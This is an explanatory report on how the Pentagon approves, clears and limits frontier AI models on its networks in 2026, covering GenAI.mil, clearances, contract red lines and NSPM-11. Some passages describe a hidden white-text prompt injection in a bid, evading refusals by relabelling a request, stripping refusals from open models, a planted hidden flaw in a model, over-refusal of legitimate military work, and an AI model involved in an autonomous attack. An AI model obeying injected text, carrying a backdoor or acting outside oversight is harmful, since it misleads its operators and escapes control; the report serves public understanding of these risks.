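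For these reasons the classified version can easily fall behind the public one. The newest model may also need more chips than the isolated site has, and spare capacity in the commercial cloud can't be used to make up the difference. Functions that rely on the internet need substitutes. Vincent reports that even on the unclassified network, ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability", which someone has to refresh to include new information.

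Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, said that Google gets its commercial products approved for unclassified use faster than competitors do because it separates government users by software rather than in physically separate data centres. She has a commercial interest in saying this, but it fits what happened with Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, which is physically separate and took 18 months to get GPT-4. Google can't use this approach at the Secret level and above, where the Pentagon requires separate infrastructure.

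### The strategy of 9 January 2026

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy is a six-page memorandum in which Hegseth calls for an "AI-first" force and names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. One of them, GenAI.mil, is planned for all classification levels. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that at the end of June Stanley was still describing the move to higher levels as something the Pentagon was "looking at".

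Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". His target of 30 days from a model's public release is to be "a primary procurement criterion" in future purchases. A company that can't deliver quickly should therefore find it harder to win the next contract, though its speed depends partly on officials at DISA and the NSA.

To address delays inside the government, the memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly under the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials for a decision. Hegseth listed authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The board could presumably waive parts of DISA's cloud guide, which is a department rule, but not the Federal Information Security Modernization Act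 of 2014, which requires every agency to protect its systems in proportion to the risk. How much testing the act requires for a new chatbot is a matter of judgement, so the board may have a lot of discretion.

The CDAO also reports to Michael, so the same official is responsible for deploying models quickly and for the board that can remove the checks on them. This should settle disputes faster, but a security office that objects has to persuade someone whose own programme is being held up.

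Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" usually means how far a model does what its makers and users intend. He gave no evidence for the comparison, and the balance of risks can hardly be the same for a tool that drafts memos as for one that helps choose targets.

### ChatGPT's 203 days

ChatGPT's entry to GenAI.mil is a good test of the 30-day rule because nearly all of it took place after Hegseth signed the memorandum.

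- 9 December 2025: The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini. Officials say that ChatGPT and other models will follow soon.
- 9 February 2026: The Pentagon and OpenAI announce that ChatGPT is coming, without giving a date. Work starts that month on a version for sensitive unclassified data.
- 5 March: OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 to the public, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reports.
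- 27 April: OpenAI announces that civilian agencies can use a newer model, GPT-5.5, in its FedRAMP service.
- 16 June: Mohammed Husain, who leads delivery of OpenAI's cyber work, tells a conference that ChatGPT is "going live extremely soon" and forecasts early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026).
- 9 July: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public after a government review, an event covered by Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.
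- 31 August: ChatGPT Mil opens on GenAI.mil, 203 days after the February announcement and about eight weeks later than Husain had forecast.

The Department of War launch notice does not name the model version. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that it was "5.4 Terra" and that GPT-5.6 Terra would arrive "soon". If the Terra version came out with the rest of GPT-5.4, it was 179 days old when the Pentagon launched it, about six times the limit, and OpenAI had since released two newer generations. GPT-5.6 was 53 days old by then, so the Pentagon had missed the limit for that model too.

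GPT-5.4 may have been the newest version ready for a government cloud when the final checks began. Nextgov/FCW reported in mid-June that the model had reached Amazon's government cloud earlier that month, three months after its public release. The Pentagon could perhaps have switched to GPT-5.6 over the summer, but it might have had to repeat some of the tests and delay the launch again.

The rule is hardest to meet when a supplier's first model arrives, since the Pentagon and the supplier have to build and test the whole environment. Updating a model already on the portal should be quicker, and it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil in April 2026, "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", as Dahut put it in Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Eight weeks is still nearly twice the limit, though some users had tried the model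 in preview for several weeks before that, so Google comes closer to the target if "deployed" is read generously to include previews. Grok did worse. Pentagon leaders had promised it for "early 2026", and it launched on the same day as ChatGPT.

Civilian agencies got GPT-5.6 sooner than the Pentagon did. They could use it through ChatGPT Enterprise by 4 August, 26 days after its public release, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). A 30-day target is therefore achievable when the service already exists and the data is less sensitive. The Pentagon has its own separate installation, and it hasn't published how much of the longer wait went on security tests, finding computing power or waiting for signatures.

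### What the slow steps are for

When chatbots first appeared, Pentagon security staff were very worried that commercial services would store what users typed and train on it, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). OpenAI promises to keep data from GenAI.mil in the government environment and not to train its public or commercial models on it. Reviewers have to check that the system works this way before anyone uses it, because a leak can't be undone.

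Manipulated inputs are harder to test for. A model reads instructions and data as the same stream of text, so it may obey a command that someone has hidden in a document. For example, a bidder could add a line to its proposal in white type, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to rank that bid first. The danger is greater when the model can act as well as answer. By April 2026 GenAI.mil users had built more than 100,000 AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and were authorised to handle sensitive unclassified data. Security assessors very probably looked at no more than a small fraction of them. In practice the Pentagon approved the tool for making agents, and it relies on that tool's limits to contain the agents staff build.

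A new model may also be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, and tests of the predecessor won't reveal them. Kelley notes that GPT-5.6 reached civilian agencies only weeks after one of OpenAI's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack.

There is also a strong case for cutting these steps. Old models carry security risks too. Hegseth's memorandum describes newer ones as "more robust" as well as smarter, and an agency stuck on last year's version keeps flaws that the developer has since fixed. When five offices review the same evidence, the fifth probably finds little new. Stanley's approach is to field a product that is 80% ready, "find out what's broken", and fix it. That seems reasonable for a drafting tool on an unclassified network. It suits an air-gapped network much less, because the developer can't see what broke and a fix may take months to arrive.

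There is little public evidence on how faster approval has affected testing. ChatGPT Mil went through months of security tests and launched late, so the 30-day rule evidently didn't force the Pentagon to skip them in that case. FedRAMP's figures cover the number of approvals and how many days they take, but don't show whether assessors now find fewer problems.

Quick approval is easier to defend if agencies watch a service closely afterwards, and GAO's June 2026 audit gives some reason to doubt that they do. The auditors examined eight cloud systems at four civilian agencies and found full continuous monitoring at only three. Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan, but they didn't always review suppliers' security reports. The audit suggests that agencies can't rely on monitoring to catch problems they missed during approval, but its sample was small and included no Pentagon systems,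 and it didn't compare fast approvals with slow ones.

The Pentagon may not learn much more from its own numbers. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure how fast the strategy's projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to count the flaws that testers find before launch or that users find afterwards.

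## How do security clearances limit who can supply and run the models?

Once officials have approved a model for a classified network, the people who install and repair it there need security clearances. Their employer also needs a clearance, and the room they work in needs its own approval. An AI company without any of these can still give a copy of its model to a cleared partner, but then the partner's staff run it.

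### People

A personnel clearance is the government's finding that it can trust someone with secrets up to a given level. A contractor puts forward an employee, who gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire on past jobs, debts and foreign contacts. In most cases, investigators at the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) check the answers, and an adjudicator there decides whether to grant the clearance. Only US citizens qualify, though the government occasionally gives a foreign national limited access to material up to the Secret level.

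DCSA's latest averages for contractors' staff, which ClearanceJobs, a news and jobs site for cleared workers, reported in September 2026, are as follows.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

At this average, an engineer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 would have received it in early November, nearly four months after GPT-5.6 came out.

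It is hard to tell whether waits are getting longer, because the new averages cover every case, whereas DCSA used to leave out the slowest tenth. Using the old method, DCSA reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret at the end of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes that government-wide figures differ again because they include a very large number of military recruits. A GAO review in December 2025 also found that 86% of agencies' figures on vetting times were inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on the job board ClearedJobs.Net.

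### Companies

A company needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it is eligible for access to classified information. DCSA grants this clearance mainly on the basis of who owns and runs the company, and the building is a separate matter. Jones lists nine conditions in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, including a legitimate need for classified access, a US location, a record of integrity and no disqualifying foreign ownership. The company must also have a cleared senior manager, a cleared security officer and a cleared official in charge of insider threats, though one person can hold more than one of these posts.

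A government office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for a clearance, because the company can't apply on its own. The sponsor must show that the company needs access to classified information for a particular piece of work. This can keep newcomers out, since companies often need a clearance to win such work.

The rules allow some ways around this circular requirement. A sponsor can put a firm forward for clearance while a competition is still open, and firms can usually bid without a clearance if nobody needs access to classified information before the award. But a winner without a clearance can't start the classified work until it gets one, so a buyer in a hurry has a reason to prefer a rival that can start immediately.

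DCSA says it is "unable to provide a timeline" for companies seeking their first facility clearance. It publishes deadlines only for the company, which has 20 days to submit ownership and governance papers and 45 days to submit its managers' investigation forms and fingerprints. Jones reports that DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing. One common mistake is sending a staff chart instead of an ownership chart. In fiscal 2025 the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances and had 247 cases pending, down from as many as 482 in earlier years. These figures don't show how long each company waits.

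### Foreign investors

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency will not clear a company under foreign ownership, control or influence until the company has limited that influence to the agency's satisfaction. The concern is that a foreign government with a stake in a supplier could press it for information or influence who works on which projects.

The remedy depends on how much power the investor has. For a small shareholder with no board seat, a board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with control might have to hand its voting rights to government-approved US citizens. Some companies set up a separate subsidiary just for US government work, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. An investor with a veto on the board can count as "key management" even without a job at the company, and DCSA decides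 whether that person needs a clearance or must be formally excluded.

A company can have foreign investors and still hold a clearance, and the government's rules describe foreign investment as useful to the defence industry. The paperwork is a bigger problem for AI companies, which raise money often and from many countries (Japan's SoftBank, for example, is a large investor in OpenAI). Company representatives told NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on industrial security, that answering the ownership form's question about agreements with foreign persons takes months of internal work. They also wanted more than the current 30 days to report significant changes.

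Industry representatives complained in GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) that approval of such changes can take a year and that a company can submit only one at a time. A company that raised money twice in a year could therefore have to wait for a decision on the first change before submitting the second.

### Rooms

A cleared company needs a separate approval to keep classified material on its own premises. About 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of the total, keep none, and their staff work at government sites or in other contractors' rooms. Some intelligence work must be done in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to prevent intrusion, eavesdropping and electronic surveillance. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredits most SCIFs used for Pentagon work.

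An industry representative told the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee in March 2026 that accrediting a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months. Authorising a contractor's classified computer system is much quicker. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took 64 days on average, against a limit of 90.

The need for classified space excludes more companies than facility clearances do, because a company has to pay for the space in advance. According to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), companies have to invest millions before they know whether they have won the work, and building and accrediting the space can take several years. Plante Moran is a consultancy that advises on such projects, but the Pentagon also describes the cost and delay as a barrier.

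The government has started several schemes to share rooms:

- The defence act for fiscal 2025 set up a pilot in which small contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* had proposed such a pilot at no cost to the Pentagon, on the grounds that a commercial market already existed.
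- IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, asked in spring 2026 for proposals to build and run accredited rooms for companies, as G2Xchange's *SCIF Space OT* (2026) records.
- In September 2026 the Department of War (2026) announced about 50 mobile SCIFs, which it plans to place at military bases and industry sites.

These schemes should help small firms most, because a frontier AI company can afford to build a room and the year's wait matters more to it than the cost. Fifty rooms is also few for a programme with more than 12,500 cleared facilities, even if most of those don't need one.

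### Repairing a model that colleagues can't see

Clearance requirements are difficult for AI companies to meet because many of their researchers are foreign nationals and can't get a full clearance. If a model misbehaves in classified work, the researcher who best understands why may not be allowed to see what it did.

Suppose a model keeps misreading the dates in one type of intercepted message. A cleared engineer can see the fault on the agency's network, but can't email the message to uncleared colleagues. The engineer has to describe the problem in general terms or invent an unclassified example that triggers the same error. If the error appears only with real messages, the colleagues can't reproduce it. When they find a fix, the new version has to go through the transfer and approval steps again.

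No frontier AI company appears to have published how many cleared staff it has. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises cleared engineers to help the government on site, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed during its dispute with the Pentagon, says that the government had consistently given its staff the clearances they needed and that these were still in place in March. It also says that in 2024 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to help the Department of Energy test a model in a Top Secret setting.

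A developer with cleared staff still loses remote access to its model on an isolated network. Its cleared engineers see only what the agency shows them, on the agency's premises. Once Claude is on a classified Pentagon network, Anthropic has no access to it, according to the *Anthropic DC Circuit Pentagon Appeal Brief* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in saying this in court, but the judge in a related case found the point undisputed (*Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order*, 2026).

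Anthropic has partly got around this by building special versions of its models, called Claude Gov, based on feedback from its government customers. These versions are better at some languages and less likely to refuse to handle classified documents. Feedback works for problems that customers notice and are free to describe, but it is much less useful for subtle errors, which a researcher might find only by reading thousands of real answers.

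### What faster vetting has achieved

Investigations have become much faster. The time they take fell from 157 days to 60 for Top Secret and similar posts, and from 68 to 40 for Secret and similar posts, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which covers the whole government up to mid-2026. These figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases, which partly explains why they are so much lower than the contractors' averages.

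The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) cut its backlog of pending investigations from roughly 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 98,000 in January 2026, but by mid-2026 it had risen above 152,000 as more people applied. DCSA also now checks cleared staff continuously instead of every five years or so, and in one quarter the number of alerts awaiting a closer look rose from 9,000 to 27,000. An unresolved alert can stop an engineer from moving to a new classified project.

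Faster investigations also moved part of the backlog to the next stage, the clearance decision. By March 2026, about 12,000 finished investigations were waiting for one. DCSA expected a significant improvement by the next quarter, but in the September figures the decision was still the longest stage. A DCSA official said the agency is trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that it then passes to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Particular checks may now take hours, as the headline claims, but the average contractor still waits about eight months for a Top Secret clearance.

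An Air Force pilot programme has been more clearly successful. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that it cut the time needed to give already cleared contractors access to compartmented intelligence by 60–80%, saving about $100 million a year in lost working time. The other services have not yet copied it. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security agencies, also offers AI companies help with personnel vetting.

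### Who gains, and what the checks protect

These rules favour companies that already have cleared staff and rooms. Moving a cleared person to another job within the Pentagon's system takes about two days, compared with 243 days for a new Top Secret clearance, so a firm with thousands of cleared employees can staff a project almost at once. The main contractor on a classified contract must also hold a facility clearance, even if its subcontractors do all the classified work. An uncleared AI company therefore has to work as a subcontractor to a cleared integrator, rather than take the main contract and hire the integrator for the classified part.

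Anthropic entered this market through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, months before its first direct agreement with the CDAO. Cleared contractors can also sponsor newcomers for clearance, which gives them some influence over who joins the market. These requirements probably delay a rich AI company by a year or two and make it dependent on partners, and they might lead a small firm to give up.

The rules address a real threat. Foreign entities try to steal classified information and technology from US companies thousands of times a year, according to GAO. In fiscal 2025, DCSA recorded 815 security violations at cleared contractors, most of which involved secret material ending up on unclassified systems. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that an inspection is late. Many inspections are late, since the agency covers roughly 49% of the facilities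 that need a yearly assessment, according to Jones. Clearing many more companies without hiring more inspectors would make the delays worse.

Shortening the wait for personnel clearances is easier to defend, because leaving a file for three months before an adjudicator opens it adds no security. About 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, so most of the delay falls on people who will pass. That doesn't make the checks pointless, since they may deter people who would fail.

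Clearances also leave a gap specific to AI. The government requires them for the engineers who handle its secrets, but not for the much larger group who train a commercial model. If one of that group planted a hidden flaw, the flaw could enter the classified network inside an approved copy of the model. Buying through a cleared integrator doesn't remove this risk, because the integrator supplies the same model.

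## Who decides what the models may be used for?

A clearance lets an engineer run a model on a classified network, and an authorisation to operate lets the model process classified data, but neither determines what an officer may ask the model to do. For instance, an analyst might want the model to work out which Americans attended a protest, using phone-location records that the government bought from a data broker. The supplier can try to prevent this through the contract, the model's training, or filters and staff that check how people use it. The Pentagon and its suppliers argued for much of 2026 over which of these limits the department should accept.

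### Where a limit can sit

A limit in a contract is a promise by the agency, and it doesn't prevent anyone from entering a prohibited request. Suppliers usually begin with a usage policy, their standard rules on what customers may do with a model, and the contract either adopts those rules or replaces them. If the agency breaks a limit, the supplier can respond only if it learns of the breach. It can then protest, end the contract or sue.

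A developer can train a model to decline some kinds of request by rewarding it for refusing them. This changes the model's weights, so the refusals don't depend on anyone monitoring its use. The training is imprecise because the model can judge a request only from the text it receives. It might refuse to name protesters and then do the same work when the analyst relabels the march as "event 14". It might also refuse something harmless, such as translating a captured bomb-making manual for a disposal team.

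A filter is often a second, smaller model (a classifier) that reads prompts and answers and blocks or flags those in a forbidden category. The supplier can adjust the filter much faster than it can retrain the main model. The supplier's staff can also review flagged cases, or sit with users to see what they are doing.

An air-gapped network weakens some of these limits much more than others.

| Limit | What remains of it behind an air gap | Who can loosen it |
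|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Its full legal force, but the supplier can't see a breach | The two parties, by amending the contract |
| Training | All of it, because the refusals sit in the copied weights | The developer, by supplying a different version |
| Filters | The software still runs, but warnings and updates cross the gap only with the agency's help | Whoever controls the servers and settings |
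| Supplier's staff | Cleared staff on the agency's premises, who see what the agency shows them | The agency, by narrowing their access |

Open models are an exception. An agency that holds a model's files can retrain the model itself so that it no longer refuses requests, and then hardly any of the supplier's limits remain.

Suppliers may know very little about how the military uses their models. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept. A contract clause about targeting is of little use to a company in that position unless the customer reports its own breaches. Of the limits a supplier can set, refusals trained into the model hold up best on an air-gapped network, so a military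 customer has the most reason to bargain over them.

### "Any lawful use"

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technology meant to injure people. A company can tighten its usage policy as easily as loosen it, which would worry any commander who had planned an operation around its model.

The Pentagon asked AI companies to accept a clause letting it use their models for "all lawful purposes", even if their own policies prohibit some of those uses (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Anthropic was willing to adapt its policy but would not drop its exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

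Under such a clause, much depends on what the law forbids, and it restricts weapons less than many people assume. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which is a department policy, not a statute. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

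Military officials and outside analysts disagree about what the directive requires. A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". An Army colonel said much the same about the earlier version in 2021, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replied that the colonel was "simply wrong" (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). If CSIS's reading also holds for the 2023 version, "any lawful use" probably covers some weapons that strike without a person approving each target. The dispute is still somewhat hypothetical for frontier models, because as of April 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using one inside an autonomous weapon.

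### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI published an account of its classified deal on 28 February, the day after reaching it. OpenAI named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The parts of the contract it quoted are narrower than these red lines.

The main clause allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It then bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". This restriction does not apply where no such rule exists.

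OpenAI says the government can't weaken the deal by changing the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published wording only partly supports this. It specifies the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires testing, but its sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The unpublished part of the contract may resolve this.

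OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days. The first text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring under some constraint. On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought on the open market. That ban would apply to an analyst who wants to identify protesters. But it depends on intent, so a search for foreign agents that also examines thousands of Americans' data might not break it. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

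OpenAI also relies heavily on technical controls. It runs its own filters and doesn't put its models on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. It argues that a model available only through the cloud can't power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device.

That argument assumes that the drone is the weapon, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* contends that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets is also part of an autonomous weapon. Such software can run in a data centre and send coordinates to the drone. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. OpenAI's approach does rule out a model steering a drone that has lost its connection, but the company has to rely on the contract and its filters to stop a model from choosing a drone's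 target remotely.

OpenAI promises to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But a classified cloud can be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks), and then the company can check only if its security-cleared staff can read the filters' records. The contract amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight" that may deal with this, but the government blacked out the whole section before releasing the amendment.

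### Google, xAI and the missing papers

Much less is known about the other companies' terms. None of the Google or xAI papers that The Intercept obtained has an oversight section. However, the government had released a classified-network contract only for OpenAI, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others, so it is unclear whether Google and xAI accepted weaker terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts, but the May agreements, which cover both companies, allow "lawful operational use".

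All four original agreements from July 2025, including Anthropic's, mention refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this language casts doubt on the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic later announced. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence on its own, since it could cover an unarmed drone or a program that defends a network. Goodfriend also points out that the companies' engineers work closely with the military, which is stronger evidence.

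The February amendment provides for OpenAI to place engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use the system. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run US operations around the world. OpenAI presents these engineers as a safeguard, and they would see more than anyone at the company's headquarters. But their main job is to make the model useful to the command. An engineer who objects to a task is objecting to a customer, and may not be able to describe the task to colleagues without security clearance.

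### The request for fewer refusals

Two of the released documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said the government had released these drafts by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, and that the signed agreement reflects those restrictions.

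Both accounts can be true, because a draft is reasonable evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted. OpenAI had already said in February that it would not supply "guardrails off" models or remove key safeguards to improve performance. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the contract while so much of it is redacted.

An agency can have a legitimate reason to ask for fewer refusals. Developers train public models to treat questions about explosives and poisons with caution, but these are ordinary subjects for an army, and Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to reduce mistaken refusals of this kind. It is hard to remove these without also removing justified refusals. A contract that set only a low refusal rate would count both kinds equally, so the supplier could meet it by making the model more obedient in general.

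### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which extended the Pentagon's approach to every agency with a national security role. The text, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
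- **Assurance:** the AI they use must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must test it.
- **Accountability:** they may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The memorandum never uses the phrase "any lawful use", but its limit on surveillance again comes down to what the law forbids.

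Its most important rule for suppliers, in the assurance pillar, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It isn't clear whether approval could excuse all of these acts or only modification. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* applies the approval condition to all of them.

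The rule covers what a supplier is able to do, even if the supplier never does it. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's February agreement, which gives the company "full discretion" over its filters. A filter that blocks a request prevents a use of the system, and updating the filter might count as a material change. The government could avoid the conflict by approving the filters in advance, but then OpenAI would no longer have full discretion. An air-gapped model meets the rule almost automatically, because the supplier can't access it.

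Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars. They can do this for default, if the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, even if the supplier did nothing wrong. The requirement also covers subcontractors, including model companies that sell only through an integrator. The memorandum doesn't define a "pattern", so a company negotiating hard over its usage policy can't easily tell when its conduct would count as one.

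An agency can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing information about threats. The agency's head must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense interpreted the termination rule as aimed at Anthropic, and the waivers as a way for the NSA to keep using that company's Claude Mythos model.

NSM-11 also rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI. A framework published alongside NSM-25 banned some uses, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required extra checks on other "high-impact" uses. The White House says NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers.

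EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, accuses the new memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, from an advocacy group, is more favourable, citing the updated military policies and the plans to hire technical experts. Much depends on rules that agencies still have to write. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's four pillars will become contract requirements.

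### The deadlines of 3 September and 3 October

Trump cancelled the old rules immediately but gave agencies 90 or 120 days to write the new ones.

| Due | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 (90 days) | Update Directive 3000.09; issue a policy for AI in national security systems; issue a classified annex; plan how agencies will get enough computing power |
| 3 October 2026 (120 days) | Revise purchasing so that agencies get new models quickly from several suppliers; set standard testing methods and basic security practices; set up shared data and model exchanges; start a training curriculum and a reserve of outside AI experts |

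The Pentagon appears to have missed the deadline for the autonomous weapons directive, or at least had not published a new version by early December. Outsiders would struggle to check many of the other tasks because the annex is secret, the purchasing reviews are internal, and the testing methods and security strategy go to White House officials before publication.

Taking longer over the directive may be better than rushing it. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026) that a rapid rewrite could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or gave operators less room for judgement. The delay also keeps the 2023 version in force, so OpenAI's "Department policy" clause still means what it meant in February.

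### The chain of command or the supplier

The administration wants the military chain of command to set the limits. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and officers who break the law of war can face a court martial. An AI company's board is unelected, and a supplier that could veto a lawful order would have some control over military operations without having to answer for the outcome. With several suppliers, the rules might also differ between pieces of software. The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

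This is a strong argument about who should have the final say, but it assumes that the chain of command will restrain itself. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can change it. In October, Eisner (2026) reported GAO's finding that military AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Critics at a September hearing in Washington also warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer with ten seconds to approve a target is still legally responsible but can do little to catch a mistake.

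The main argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a developer has tested its model more than any customer has, and may know about failures that the military would otherwise discover only in combat. Amodei made this argument when refusing the Pentagon's request. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

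However, the comparison works much better for weapons than for surveillance. Whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, and government testers could check the developer's answer. But an AI company has no special expertise on political questions, such as whether the state should be allowed to track protesters with data it has bought. Companies also change their minds, as OpenAI and Google did about military work, and they have a commercial interest in pleasing large customers.

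A single supplier's refusal may also achieve little. Within weeks of Anthropic's refusal to sign, the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The refusal drew a lot of publicity to the issue and, judging by OpenAI's red lines, seems to have influenced OpenAI's terms, but it did not keep frontier models off classified networks. Suppliers could set a firm limit only by agreeing on one, which might break competition law.

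### Congress and the courts

Congress can pass laws that bind both the defence department and its AI suppliers. Neither a defence secretary nor a company can waive or rewrite a statute, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. A statute would also spare suppliers from negotiating constitutional questions in a sales contract.

So far Congress has mostly asked for plans and reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal 2026 created a steering committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, with a report due by 31 January 2027. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, so the Pentagon is largely advising itself. The act also has a provision on waivers from the autonomous weapons policy.

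The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it finished in June. The AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the main text. They would turn the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law and require that:

- operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control
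- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the Pentagon's independent testing office checks that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts
- the Pentagon keeps a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- nobody uses AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The rules on records and incidents may matter most in practice, because neither suppliers nor Congress can judge whether a limit is working without knowing what happened. The draft still urges the department to "maximize uses" of military AI. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills, even though surveillance may be where lawful and acceptable use differ most. It also gives more work to a testing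 office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

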